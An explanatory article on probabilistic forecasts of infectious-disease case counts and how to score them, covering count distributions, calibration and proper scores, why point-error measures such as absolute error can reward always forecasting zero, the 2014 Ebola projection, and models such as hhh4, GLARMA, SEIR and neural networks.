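# Probabilistic forecasts of infectious-disease counts and how to assess them

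## Disease counts, predictive distributions and what makes a forecast good

Health agencies track infectious diseases by counting new cases in a week, hospital admissions, deaths, or people ill on a given day. A probabilistic forecast of such a count gives a probability for each possible value. Assessing the forecast means comparing these probabilities with the single count observed later. Most methods for doing this come from weather forecasting and economics, where the outcome is usually continuous, such as temperature or inflation, and they need some care when applied to counts.

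Epidemic forecasting is fairly young. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, date its scientific form to 1971, when Baroyan and colleagues predicted the course of an influenza epidemic in the main cities of the Soviet Union. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, found that the number of articles on the subject had grown sevenfold since 2005, compared with threefold for articles on forecasting in general. The argument that forecasts from routine surveillance should be probabilistic is more recent. Held, Meyer and Bracher (2017) made it at length in *Probabilistic forecasting in infectious disease epidemiology*.

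### Incidence and prevalence

The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), which the government declared in May 2026, gives a typical weekly series. Laboratories confirmed 240 new cases in the week to 21 June, 579 in the week to 9 August and 563 in the week to 23 August, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) *Weekly External Situation Reports 06*, *13* and *15* (2026) respectively. By the week of 8–14 November the number had fallen to 456, according to Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026), which draws on official and unofficial sources. Neighbouring Uganda had 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the same four weeks.

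These are incidence counts, which are the numbers of new cases recorded in a set period and place. Epidemiologists also use "incidence" for a rate per head of population, but the forecasts here are of the number itself. A prevalence count is the number of people who have the disease at a given time. On 23 August, WHO counted 846 patients in isolation or under care in the DRC, enough to fill 64.7% of the 1,308 available beds. A patient who is ill for two weeks enters the incidence series once but appears in fourteen daily prevalence counts, so neighbouring prevalence counts resemble each other far more than neighbouring incidence counts do.

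Both kinds of count depend on rules that a forecaster has to know. Subtracting the 2,680 deaths and 1,215 recoveries in the same WHO report from its 5,584 confirmed cases leaves 1,689 people, twice the number in isolation. Either figure could be described as the number of people with Ebola on 23 August. Sources also date cases differently. WHO's chart of the outbreak uses the day of report, whereas the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention plots measles cases by the week in which the rash appeared, and revises recent weeks as more reports arrive (CDC, 2026).

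### From a single number to a distribution

A point forecast is one number. In an example from Lauer and colleagues, a point forecast for dengue haemorrhagic fever in Singapore in some future week might be 25 cases. A probabilistic forecast for the same week might also have 25 as its most likely value, but with a probability of only 10%. It would also give the probabilities of the other counts, which together make up the remaining 90%.

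Let p(k) be the forecast probability that the count is exactly k, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Together these probabilities make up the predictive distribution, and they sum to one. The cumulative probability

P(k) = p(0) + p(1) + … + p(k)

is the forecast probability that the count is k or less. By convention P(−1) = 0, as *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), the paper on a software package for scoring forecasts, also has it. The convention makes p(k) = P(k) − P(k−1) hold at zero too.

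The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when many people each have a small chance of becoming a case, independently of one another. It has a single parameter, the mean μ:

p(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, μ, so the mean alone fixes the spread. With a mean of 25, the probability of exactly 25 cases is 8%, so the dengue example is slightly narrower than a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 563, the standard deviation is about 24, and 95% of the probability lies between roughly 517 and 610. Few people who had followed the Ebola series would consider that range wide enough for the following week's count.

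Case counts vary more than this, partly because people infect each other, so cases arrive in groups. CDC linked 94% of the measles cases confirmed in the United States in 2026 up to 6 August (2,309 of 2,465) to outbreaks of three or more related cases. If cases always came in independent clusters of five, the variance of the count would be five times its mean. Reporting adds more noise. Global.health notes that two of the DRC's daily situation reports in late July never appeared, and that on another occasion the cumulative total jumped because officials had merged provincial databases. Nobody knows next week's expected count either, so a forecast has to cover uncertainty about the mean as well as the scatter around it.

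The negative binomial distribution allows for the extra spread. Suppose the Poisson mean is itself random, following a gamma distribution (a flexible distribution on the positive numbers) with average μ and variance μ²/r. The resulting count is negative binomial, with

p(k) = [Γ(k + r) / (Γ(r) k!)] · [r/(r + μ)]^r · [μ/(r + μ)]^k

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. The variance is μ + μ²/r: the first term is the Poisson scatter and the second comes from the moving mean. A smaller size r means more spread, and as r grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. Authors differ in how they write it. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025), which uses the distribution for daily case counts because of measurement error, behaviour and chance, has the variance as mean plus φ times the mean squared, so that φ is 1/r.

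A negative binomial distribution with a mean of 4 and r = 2 has a variance of 12, compared with 4 for a Poisson distribution with the same mean. The probability of no cases is 11% instead of 1.8%, and the probability of ten or more is 7.5% instead of 0.8%. The effect of r depends heavily on the mean. When r = 10, a mean of 1 gives a variance of 1.1, close to the Poisson value of 1, but a mean of 500 gives a standard deviation of 160 instead of 22.

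### Five forms of a count forecast

Only some forecasters give assessors the full list of probabilities, either by writing out each one or by naming a distribution and giving its parameters.

Other forecasts consist of simulated samples. nfidd's *Forecasting concepts*, a training session for epidemiologists, gives an example. Its model uses 71 days of symptom onsets to simulate the next 28 days. For each simulated day, it draws a new reproduction number (how many people one case infects on average), calculates the resulting infections and the expected number of onsets, and draws a count from a Poisson distribution with that mean. Each run gives one possible future, and across many runs, the share with k cases or fewer on a given day estimates P(k).

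A binned forecast groups the possible counts and gives one probability to each group. The Florida dengue forecasts in *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases* (2025) have a bin for zero, then bins for 1–5, 6–10 and so on up to 50, then wider bins up to 250 and one bin for all counts above 250.

Forecasts are now very commonly reported as quantiles. The q-quantile of a count forecast is the smallest k for which P(k) is at least q, and a pair of quantiles, such as 5% and 95%, bounds a central 90% prediction interval. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts of cases, admissions and deaths during the pandemic, collected them as quantiles. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this format rules out the logarithmic score, which needs the full distribution. *EpiFlow* (2026), a forecasting framework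 that uses wastewater data, reports a median and eleven intervals and scores them with the weighted interval score, which it describes as the field's de facto standard.

Finally, as Held and Meyer note, many count forecasts come summarised as just a mean and a variance. The negative binomial forecast with mean 4 and r = 2 looks like this in each form:

| Form | What the assessor receives |
|---|---|
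| Full probabilities | 0.111, 0.148, 0.148, 0.132, 0.110, … for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … |
| Simulated samples | 1,000 whole numbers, about 111 of them zero |
| Bins | 0: 0.111; 1–5: 0.626; 6–10: 0.209; over 10: 0.054 |
| Quantiles | 5%: 0; 25%: 1; 50%: 3; 75%: 6; 95%: 11 |
| Mean and variance | 4 and 12 |

All the other rows can be calculated from the full probabilities, but recovering the full probabilities from those rows requires further assumptions. Many distributions have mean 4 and variance 12, and the quantiles do not determine how the probability between 6 and 11 is divided among the counts in that range.

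### Calibration, sharpness and proper scores

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) set up the standard framework for judging forecast quality. On each occasion t, the forecaster issues a distribution F_t, and the outcome is a random draw from the true distribution G_t. The ideal forecaster has F_t = G_t every time. Assessors never see G_t, so they have to judge forecasts using only the forecasts themselves and the outcomes.

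Calibration is the agreement between predictive distributions and observations. If a forecaster is calibrated, events with a forecast probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time, and the observations look like draws from the predictive distributions (y_t ~ F_t). An assessor needs a run of forecasts to judge calibration, because a single count cannot show whether a probability of 30% was right.

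Calibration alone does not make a forecast good, as a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows. Each round drew a value μ_t from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ_t and variance 1. One forecaster knew μ_t and issued the ideal forecast. Another ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time, with mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 rounds both passed the usual calibration check, and so did two other forecasters with errors built in. A forecaster who repeats the historical distribution of influenza counts for each calendar week is like the second forecaster. The probabilities may be right on average over the years, but they don't show whether the current winter is unusually bad.

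Such forecasters differ in sharpness, the concentration of the predictive distribution. For a count forecast, sharpness can be measured by the variance, σ² = Σ (k − μ)² p(k), or by the width of a central prediction interval, with smaller values meaning a sharper forecast. Neither measure uses the observed count, so sharpness has no value on its own. A forecast that puts all its probability on 563 is as sharp as possible but almost certain to be wrong. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration, an aim that epidemiologists have adopted. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture, in loose terms, that this aim leads to the ideal forecast, but none of the three kinds of calibration they define is strict enough on its own to guarantee it.

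A scoring rule turns a forecast and an observation into one number, S(P, y), here a penalty, so lower is better. The rule is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. In notation, if Y follows P, then

E[S(P, Y)] ≤ E[S(Q, Y)] for every other distribution Q.

The rule is strictly proper if equality holds only when Q = P. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* explains that under such a rule "any deviation from F leads to a worsening of expected scores", where F is the forecaster's actual belief.

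An improper scoring rule can look reasonable. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that Uganda will report any new Ebola case next week. Under the absolute score, the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if a case occurs, 0 if not). Stating 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while stating 0% gives only 0.30, so the forecaster gains by claiming false certainty. Held and Meyer advise against the absolute score for this reason. The Brier score squares the distance, which lowers the expected penalty for stating 30% to 0.21 and leaves the penalty for stating 0% at 0.30. A proper score also assesses calibration and sharpness together. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* notes that calibration is one component of accuracy under any proper score, and that improving it improves the score.

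### Where counts upset the standard tools

Gneiting and colleagues developed their checks for continuous outcomes. Disease counts are whole numbers that are never negative and often zero, and their size varies greatly from place to place. These properties cause problems at different points in the assessment.

The main calibration check, the probability integral transform (PIT), fails for counts because they are whole numbers. The PIT is the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed value, and it should be uniformly distributed. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, a study of Ebola forecasts for Sierra Leone, notes that for incidence counts it is not uniform even when every forecast is ideal. Coverage, the share of observations inside a forecast's prediction intervals, is also affected, because a 90% interval with whole-number ends can rarely contain exactly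 90% of the probability.

Counts cannot fall below zero, which makes normal approximations, and the tests and intervals based on them, less reliable when counts are low. A normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 12 has 12% of its probability below zero, and its central 95% interval runs from −2.8 to 10.8. For large counts the error is negligible. In *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, Kolassa (2016) describes the same problem in shop sales, where finer data had produced series with lower and lower counts, and concludes that methods made for continuous distributions were no longer suitable.

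Zeros are more common in state counts than national totals suggest. CDC's *Nationally Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions, United States* (2026) lists 38 measles cases acquired in the country for the week ending 6 June 2026: 20 in Pennsylvania, 17 in Virginia, one in Florida and none anywhere else. Absolute percentage error divides by the observed count, so it is undefined for every other state. The logarithm of zero is also undefined, and the nfidd session's log-scale plots produce a software warning about infinite values. *Analyzing count data using a time series model with an exponentially decaying covariance structure* (2020), following Kolassa, rejects squared and absolute error for counts as well as percentage error, and favours judging the full distribution.

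Differences in outbreak size distort averages of absolute errors, and of many scores, across places. A 10% error in forecasting the DRC's 563 Ebola cases is 56 cases, nearly three times the number Uganda confirmed in its whole outbreak.

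## The case for probabilistic forecasts and the limits of single numbers

Economics and finance took up probabilistic forecasting before epidemiology did. By 2007, as Gneiting and colleagues noted, the Bank of England was issuing its inflation forecasts as predictive distributions, and financial risk managers were doing the same for portfolio values. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) reviews the general theory, with weather prediction as its main example. Held and Meyer cite it to support the view that forecasts should be probabilistic, and name two works that brought this view into the study of infectious diseases.

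Held and colleagues argued in a 2017 lecture that public health depends on forecasts of how a disease will spread, that these forecasts are uncertain, and that they should include that uncertainty. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk and colleagues, 2019), a paper on the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, ties this general argument to particular decisions. In an acute outbreak, officials often plan around a worst case, so they need to know how bad it could be and how likely it is. They may also want to know the chance that cases will pass a set threshold in the coming weeks. And they have to decide how many beds to provide. Funk and colleagues' model helped with that decision in Western Area, Sierra Leone.

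The expected number is not enough for any of these. Suppose a hospital expects four admissions next week and each patient needs a bed all week. The point forecast is four whether admissions follow a Poisson distribution with mean 4 or the negative binomial distribution with mean 4 and r = 2, but the hospital needs more beds in the second case. Under the Poisson distribution, eight beds will be enough with a probability of about 98%. Under the negative binomial, eight beds will be too few with a probability of 10%, and the hospital needs eleven to bring that below 5%.

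### The projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases

The most widely noticed Ebola forecast of 2014 was a single number. In September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at CDC projected in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by 20 January 2015. Their spreadsheet model, EbolaResponse, moved people through the stages of infection day by day and divided the sick into those in hospital, those isolated at home or in the community, and those not isolated. They fitted the model to cases reported up to late August and ran it forward assuming that nothing would change, which gave 550,000 reported cases. They then multiplied by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases.

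By 25 January the two countries had reported 19,140 cases, according to WHO's *Ebola Situation Report* (2015). That is 3.5% of the 550,000, the fair comparison because both figures leave out unreported cases. Help had arrived, so the difference does not show that the model was wrong about what would have happened without it. In a scenario from the same paper, about 70% of patients are in treatment units or effectively isolated by late December, and the epidemic has almost ended by 20 January.

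The first thing missing from the 1.4 million figure was the condition attached to it. NFIDD's *Forecasting as an epidemiological problem*, a set of course slides, separates forecasts, which are about what will happen, from scenarios, which are about what would happen under certain conditions. The figure belonged to a scenario. To turn it into a forecast, the team would have had to put probabilities on how governments, aid agencies and families would behave over the next four months.

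It also left out a great deal of uncertainty within the scenario. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. Liberia had reported 2,407 cases by 9 September, 133 days before the end of the projection. Doubling every 20 days from then gives about 240,000 cases, while doubling every 15 days gives 1.1 million, more than four times as many. The factor of 2.5 was also uncertain. It came from comparing the model's figure for beds in use on one day, 28 August, with an expert estimate of the true figure, and Meltzer and colleagues warned that it could change substantially over time and differ between regions.

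The paper lists these limitations and suggests that projections of about three months might be more appropriate. The model had done well over short periods. Its estimate was 9% too high for Liberia 11 days after the last data used to fit the model, and 7% too low for Sierra Leone after 16 days. But the 1.4 million figure spread without these caveats. The headline of Kane's report for PBS (2014) was a question about how likely 1.4 million cases were, which a single number cannot answer. The Columbia Journalism Review complained that the media had covered the worst case as though it were quite probable.

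Epidemiologists disagreed about whether the figure was useful. In LSHTM's *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate of 1.4 million* (2014), Peter Piot, a co-discoverer of the Ebola virus, said it was not, unless CDC had data nobody else had. Adam Kucharski, later a co-author of the Sierra Leone paper, said that even with caveats "a single number cannot capture the huge amount of uncertainty involved". CDC's *Questions and Answers* called the estimates "a warning and a call to action". In *Ebola*, a letter to *Nature*, Rivers (2014) argued that critics had misread the purpose of such models and that the models had helped inspire the international response. Rivers added that once the response began, case counts below the projected line were an early sign that it was working.

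Both sides have a point. To serve as a warning, the projection only had to show that inaction would be disastrous, and any figure in the hundreds of thousands would have done that. But it was of little use for deciding how many beds to build by January. According to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015), the agency's next set of estimates had a baseline, which was the best estimate, and an upper and a lower level showing the effect of small changes for better or worse. This range was more informative than one number, but CDC did not say how likely cases were to stay within it, so it was still not a probabilistic forecast.

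### What each error measure rewards

Single numbers also cause trouble when it comes to scoring them. A forecaster who has a whole distribution in mind has to pick one value from it, and which value is best depends on the error measure. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, worked out the theory. An error measure S(x, y) compares a forecast x with an observation y. It is consistent for a summary of the distribution, such as the mean, if a forecaster who reports that summary has the lowest expected error:

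E[S(summary, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every other forecast x.

Squared error is consistent for the mean. If Y has mean μ, then

E[(x − Y)²] = Var(Y) + (x − μ)²

and only the second term depends on the forecast, so x = μ is best.

Absolute error is consistent for the median. For a count this is easy to see by raising the forecast from k to k + 1. The error grows by one if the count turns out to be k or less, and shrinks by one otherwise. The expected error therefore changes by

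P(k) − [1 − P(k)] = 2P(k) − 1

which is negative until P(k) reaches one half. The forecaster should keep going up to that point, which is the median, and then stop.

Absolute percentage error divides the absolute error by the observed count. An error of two cases is 200% if the count is 1 and 20% if it is 10, so errors on low counts dominate and the measure favours low forecasts. The best forecast is the median after dividing each predicted probability p(k) by the count k and rescaling the results to sum to one. Held and Meyer call this summary "rather exotic" but note that the measure is common in influenza forecasting. Relative error divides by the forecast instead and favours high forecasts. Its best forecast is the median after multiplying each p(k) by k and rescaling.

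For the negative binomial distribution with mean 4 and r = 2, the four measures give four different answers:

| Error measure | Penalty | Summary rewarded | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (x − y)² | Mean | 4 |
| Absolute error | Distance between x and y | Median | 3 |
| Absolute percentage error | Distance divided by y | Median after weighting by 1/k | 2 (leaving out weeks with no cases) |
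| Relative error | Distance divided by x | Median after weighting by k | 6 |

All four forecasters could agree completely about the future and still report anything from 2 to 6.

Gneiting showed with a simulation that some error measures can rank unskilled forecasts above skilled ones. The quantity to forecast was a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and forecast the true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician had the lowest mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and a much lower percentage error. The optimist had the lowest relative error. Only the statistician had any skill, but the mean minimizes expected squared error,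 and the other three measures call for different values. When Gneiting added a forecaster who had the same knowledge as the statistician but reported the best value for each measure, that forecaster came first, or equal first, every time.

He therefore advises anyone who asks for point forecasts either to announce the error measure beforehand or to ask for a particular summary, such as the median, and then use a measure that is consistent for it. Asking for "a forecast" and choosing the measure later can reward forecasters for guessing what the assessor had in mind.

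### Forecasting zero every week

With small counts the problem becomes acute, because the median is often zero. Take a district where the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.6. The probability of no cases is e^(−0.6) = 0.549, which is more than half, so the median is 0. A forecaster who says zero every week has an expected absolute error equal to the mean count:

E|0 − Y| = E[Y] = 0.600

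A forecaster who reports the true mean does worse:

E|0.6 − Y| = 2 × 0.6 × 0.549 = 0.659

Under absolute error, then, forecasting zero without looking at the data scores better than forecasting the exact mean. Squared error reverses the ranking, with 0.96 for forecasting zero and 0.60 for forecasting the mean.

The same happens whenever the probability of no cases is above one half. For a Poisson distribution, this is true at any mean below 0.69. Extra spread widens that range. For a negative binomial distribution with r = 0.5, zero is the best forecast under absolute error at any mean up to 1.5. A forecaster who can tell dangerous weeks from quiet ones also gets no credit for doing so. If a Poisson mean rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the best forecast under absolute error is still zero, even though the chance of at least one case rises from 10% to 45%, which could matter a great deal to a district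 with no isolation ward.

Percentage error is undefined whenever the count is zero. An assessor can leave out the weeks with no cases, but in this district that discards 55% of the data and removes any penalty for false alarms in those weeks. The best forecast for the remaining weeks is 1, so a forecaster scored this way would do best to predict one case every week, even though most weeks have none. The best forecast from the same Poisson distribution is therefore 0, 0.6 or 1, depending on the measure.

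In *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, Kolassa (2016) makes a parallel argument about shop sales, which retailers have to predict by product, shop and day to restock. Kolassa singles out three measures as inherently unsuitable for counts: the mean absolute deviation and two related measures, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and the weighted mean absolute percentage error. MASE divides the average absolute error by that of a simple reference forecast, while the weighted percentage error divides total absolute error by total sales. Both usually avoid dividing by zero, but they still favour an always-zero forecast for a slow-selling product, because the divisor does not depend on the forecast. Kolassa recommends probabilistic forecasts, as others have for epidemics. A shop deciding how much to stock needs to know how likely it is to sell three or four of an item, just as a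 hospital needs to know how likely it is to fill its last bed.

It is also hard to tell from the mean absolute error alone whether a forecast is poor or the error is just unavoidable Poisson noise, as Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) note in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*. Even someone who knows the Poisson mean exactly and reports the median has an expected absolute error of 8% of the mean when the mean is 100, 39% when it is 4, and 100% when it is 0.6. An average error of 40% could therefore be about as good as possible for a small town with a mean count near 4, but terrible for a country with much higher counts.

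### Point errors in a current benchmark

Researchers still rank epidemic forecasts by point errors. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 forecasting models on 40 sets of case counts, covering eight diseases including COVID-19, dengue, measles and tuberculosis. The models range from repeating the last observed value to large neural networks pretrained on many other time series. For weekly data, they forecast 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead. The benchmark scores them by absolute error, root mean squared error, MASE and symmetric percentage error. Two of the pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, did best on all four measures, with no statistically significant difference between them.

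Zeros caused problems in both fitting models and scoring forecasts. In five of the 40 datasets, more than half of the counts are zero, and the share is 75% for COVID-19 in China and for Zika in Mexico. Panja and colleagues left out vector autoregression, a classical statistical model, because long runs of zeros made its estimates unreliable. They do not report the symmetric percentage error for one of the Malaysian dengue datasets, or MASE for the longer COVID-19 forecasts in Chile and Canada, because too many zeros in the test period made the values unstable.

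Absolute error and MASE reward forecasts of the median, while root mean squared error rewards forecasts of the mean, so no single number can be best under all of them when the distribution is skewed, as it usually is for case counts. The same two models lead throughout, which is some reassurance that their advantage does not depend on the choice of measure. But these measures assess only how close the forecasts are to the observed counts, not whether either model can indicate when its forecast is likely to be far off. Some of the models could provide that information. DeepAR, for example, was designed for probabilistic forecasting. Panja and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only deterministic forecasts, and plan to add probabilistic ones.

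### Objections

Many users want one number, and Gneiting gives reporting requirements, communication and tradition among the reasons why point forecasts persist. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, goes further and says that what he calls low-stakes users don't need probabilities at all. Someone curious about next week's influenza figures is probably in this group. But Raftery describes four other kinds of user: those who want a general idea of the uncertainty, those who need to know whether a change is out of line with expectations, those who want to limit the risk of a bad outcome, and those who can assign a loss to each kind of error and calculate the best decision. A health agency may have to serve all these users in the same week.

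An agency that issues a distribution can still give people a single number. It can publish the median for the press and give a hospital the 95% quantile from the same forecast. But a hospital that has only the median cannot work out how many beds would be enough in a bad week. The agency should say which summary it is giving.

A more practical worry is that people find distributions hard to understand. Looking back on eight of their Ebola projects at CDC, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that people unfamiliar with modelling struggled with assumptions and uncertainty, and might dismiss a whole model because one assumption was disputed. The modellers also had a week or less to answer most questions, which left little time for explanation.

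This is a real drawback, but it is not clear that single numbers avoid it. The forecast of 1.4 million was a single number, and people still misunderstood it. A probabilistic forecast also doesn't have to be presented as a chart. It can be summarized as a single probability, such as "There is a one in ten chance that we will need more than eight beds," which answers the question the hospital is asking.

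A carefully hedged forecast might also have moved fewer governments to act in 2014. By March 2015 ten countries had given about $2.2 billion in aid, and Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues credit the projections with part of the decision to step up the response. We can't test how governments would have responded to a different forecast. However, the paper's comparison between acting and not acting would still have held with ranges added, since the two scenarios were hundreds of thousands of cases apart.

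Finally, a distribution can be wrong, and may look more trustworthy than it is. Funk and colleagues later found that the version of their model they used for forecasts published during the epidemic was miscalibrated even one week ahead. They could discover this only because they had kept the full predictive distributions for Western Area. They did not keep the distributions for other areas, to save storage space, so nobody can check whether those forecasts were better.

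## How predictive distributions for case counts are produced

A count forecast usually combines a predicted mean with a distribution that describes how counts vary around it, typically the negative binomial. Methods differ mainly in how they predict the mean and in whether the forecaster can write the resulting distribution as a formula or has to simulate it.

### The endemic-epidemic model

The endemic-epidemic model was designed for surveillance counts. Users often call it hhh4, after the function that fits it in *surveillance*, a package for the statistical language R. It needs only past counts and the calendar, though population figures and other data can go in too. For a single place, the mean in week t is

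μ_t = ν_t + λ Y_{t−1}

where Y_{t−1} is last week's count. The endemic part, ν_t, covers cases with no link to last week's, such as imported infections, and usually rises and falls with the seasons. The epidemic part, λY_{t−1}, adds an average of λ new cases for each of last week's. Given this mean, the count is negative binomial with variance μ_t + ψμ_t², where ψ is 1/r.

Suppose ν is 1, λ is 0.5 and there were six cases last week. The mean for this week is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. If r = 2, the forecast is the negative binomial distribution from the earlier examples, and the forecaster can calculate every p(k) for the week ahead from it. The endemic part is essential when counts are low, because without it a single week with no cases would give a mean of zero, and the model would give any further cases a probability of zero.

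With several regions, the model gains a third term for infections from elsewhere:

μ_{i,t} = e_i ν_t + λ Y_{i,t−1} + φ Σ_{j≠i} w_{ji} Y_{j,t−1}

Here e_i is region i's share of the population and w_{ji} is the weight for spread from region j to region i. *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package surveillance* (2014) gives an example with weekly measles counts from 17 districts in north-west Germany. The estimates were 0.65 for λ and only 0.016 for φ, so most of the predicted cases came from a district's own recent cases. The estimate of ψ was 2.0, so a count with a predicted mean of 2 has a variance of 10. The Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, was far lower for this model (1957) than for a Poisson version with one fewer parameter (2479).

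Forecasts often need counts from more than just the previous week. Bracher and Held (2019) explain in *Endemic-epidemic models with discrete-time serial interval distributions for infectious disease prediction* that the basic model assumes exactly one week between a person's symptoms and those of the people they infect. For dengue, this interval averages 15 to 17 days. They therefore replace last week's count with a weighted average of counts from several past weeks. This average can also help when reporting is incomplete, because underreporting creates links between counts further apart in time.

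*A spatio-temporal approach to short-term prediction of visceral leishmaniasis diagnoses in India* (Nightingale, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) uses four months of past counts to predict new diagnoses. Visceral leishmaniasis is a parasitic infection spread by sandflies, and many of the 502 administrative blocks in the data now go whole years without a case. A new case in a previously unaffected area triggers twelve months of active searching, so further cases tend to follow partly because health workers are looking for them.

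### Time-series models for log counts and for counts

General forecasting software often assumes normally distributed data. To use it for counts, forecasters can take logarithms, fit the model and transform the forecast back. Meyer does this in *Forecasting Swiss ILI counts using forecast::auto.arima*, a worked example with weekly counts of influenza-like illness. Meyer uses an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, which predicts each value from recent values and recent errors, and adds terms for the season and Christmas week.

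The forecast for the log count is normal, so the forecast for the count is log-normal. If its median is 1,000 and the standard deviation on the log scale is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 375 to 2,660 and the mean is 1,133. The log-normal is also a named distribution, but it is continuous. Meyer found that converting the forecast to whole numbers hardly changed its scores, because the Swiss counts are large.

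GLARMA (generalized linear autoregressive moving average) models leave the counts as they are and take the logarithm of the mean instead:

log μ_t = x_t β + Z_t

The regression part, x_t β, contains things like season, trend and weather. Z_t carries forward recent surprises:

Z_t = φ_1 (Z_{t−1} + e_{t−1}) + … + φ_p (Z_{t−p} + e_{t−p}), where e_t = (Y_t − μ_t)/σ_t

so each e_t is a past forecast error measured in standard deviations.

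HIDDA.forecasting's *Forecasting Swiss ILI counts using glarma::glarma* fits such a model to the same Swiss data, with four weeks of memory and φ_1 = 0.26. If Z was zero last week and the count was one standard deviation above its mean, Z rises to 0.26 and the mean for this week rises by 30%. The memory also removes much of the unexplained spread. The model has r = 5.1, compared with 1.5 for a regression with the same season and Christmas terms but no memory. At a mean of 5,000 cases, this lowers the standard deviation from about 4,100 to 2,200. The one-week-ahead forecast is a negative binomial distribution, as with hhh4.

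### Transmission models with a reporting layer

Transmission models describe how people infect each other. An SEIR model divides the population into susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered people. Each day,

new infections = β_t × I_t × S_t / N

where β_t is the transmission rate, I_t the number of infectious people and S_t/N the susceptible share of the population. If β_t is 0.2, 100 people are infectious and almost everyone is susceptible, about 20 people become infected that day. If people stay infectious for seven days on average, the reproduction number is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4.

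The Ebola model in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* is of this kind. Its inputs were the weekly case counts and figures from patient records, including an average incubation period of 9.4 days. Funk and colleagues had no data on many things that change transmission, such as people's behaviour, so they let the logarithm of β_t take a small random step each day. In the reporting layer, each reported count is a draw from a negative binomial distribution whose mean is the number of new cases in the simulation.

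Each week the team estimated the initial reproduction number, the initial number of infectious people, the extra spread in reporting and the typical size of the daily steps. They used particle Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many combinations of parameters and epidemic histories, with more plausible ones appearing more often. They kept 5,000 of these combinations and ran each forward for up to ten weeks. The forecast is therefore a set of simulated counts rather than a distribution given by a formula.

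The random steps add up quickly. If the standard deviation of the daily step is 0.1, the transmission rate four weeks from now has a 95% range of 0.35 to 2.8 times its current value. One way to limit this drift is to hold the rate at its last estimate, as Funk and colleagues did in some of their forecasts. Another is to pull the rate back towards a long-run level. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) takes this approach in its 100,000 simulated epidemics. The logarithm of the reproduction number varies around zero, so the reproduction number tends to return to one.

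A renewal model is related to a compartmental model but is simpler because it has no compartments. *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* (Sesay, Ngunyi and Imboga, 2026) includes one in its comparison of forecasting methods for Freetown, Sierra Leone. The model's mean forecast is a seasonal reproduction number times a weighted average of the last three months' counts, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This resembles the epidemic part of hhh4 with no endemic part, so three consecutive months without cases would bring the forecast to zero permanently. In Freetown, 22 of the 120 months had no cases.

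### Neural networks and a language-model system

The main neural network in the Freetown comparison is a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM), which processes a sequence both forwards and backwards. Its inputs are the last twelve monthly counts and a second set containing the time of year, selected past counts, and the previous month's rainfall, temperature and humidity.

Two BiLSTM layers and an ordinary layer turn the sequence of counts into 64 numbers, which the network combines with the second set of inputs. For each of the next three months, it calculates a mean μ, which must be positive, and a dispersion α (equal to 1/r), which must lie between 0.0001 and 2. These two numbers define a negative binomial distribution, so the forecast is a distribution over whole-number counts even though the network's outputs are continuous. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise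 the probability that these distributions give to the observed counts.

Sesay and colleagues train five such networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. They then adjust the cumulative probabilities using earlier forecasts and outcomes from the training period. The networks have at most 120 months of data to learn from, which is little for their size, and a simpler count model that uses the previous month's count and mean scored better.

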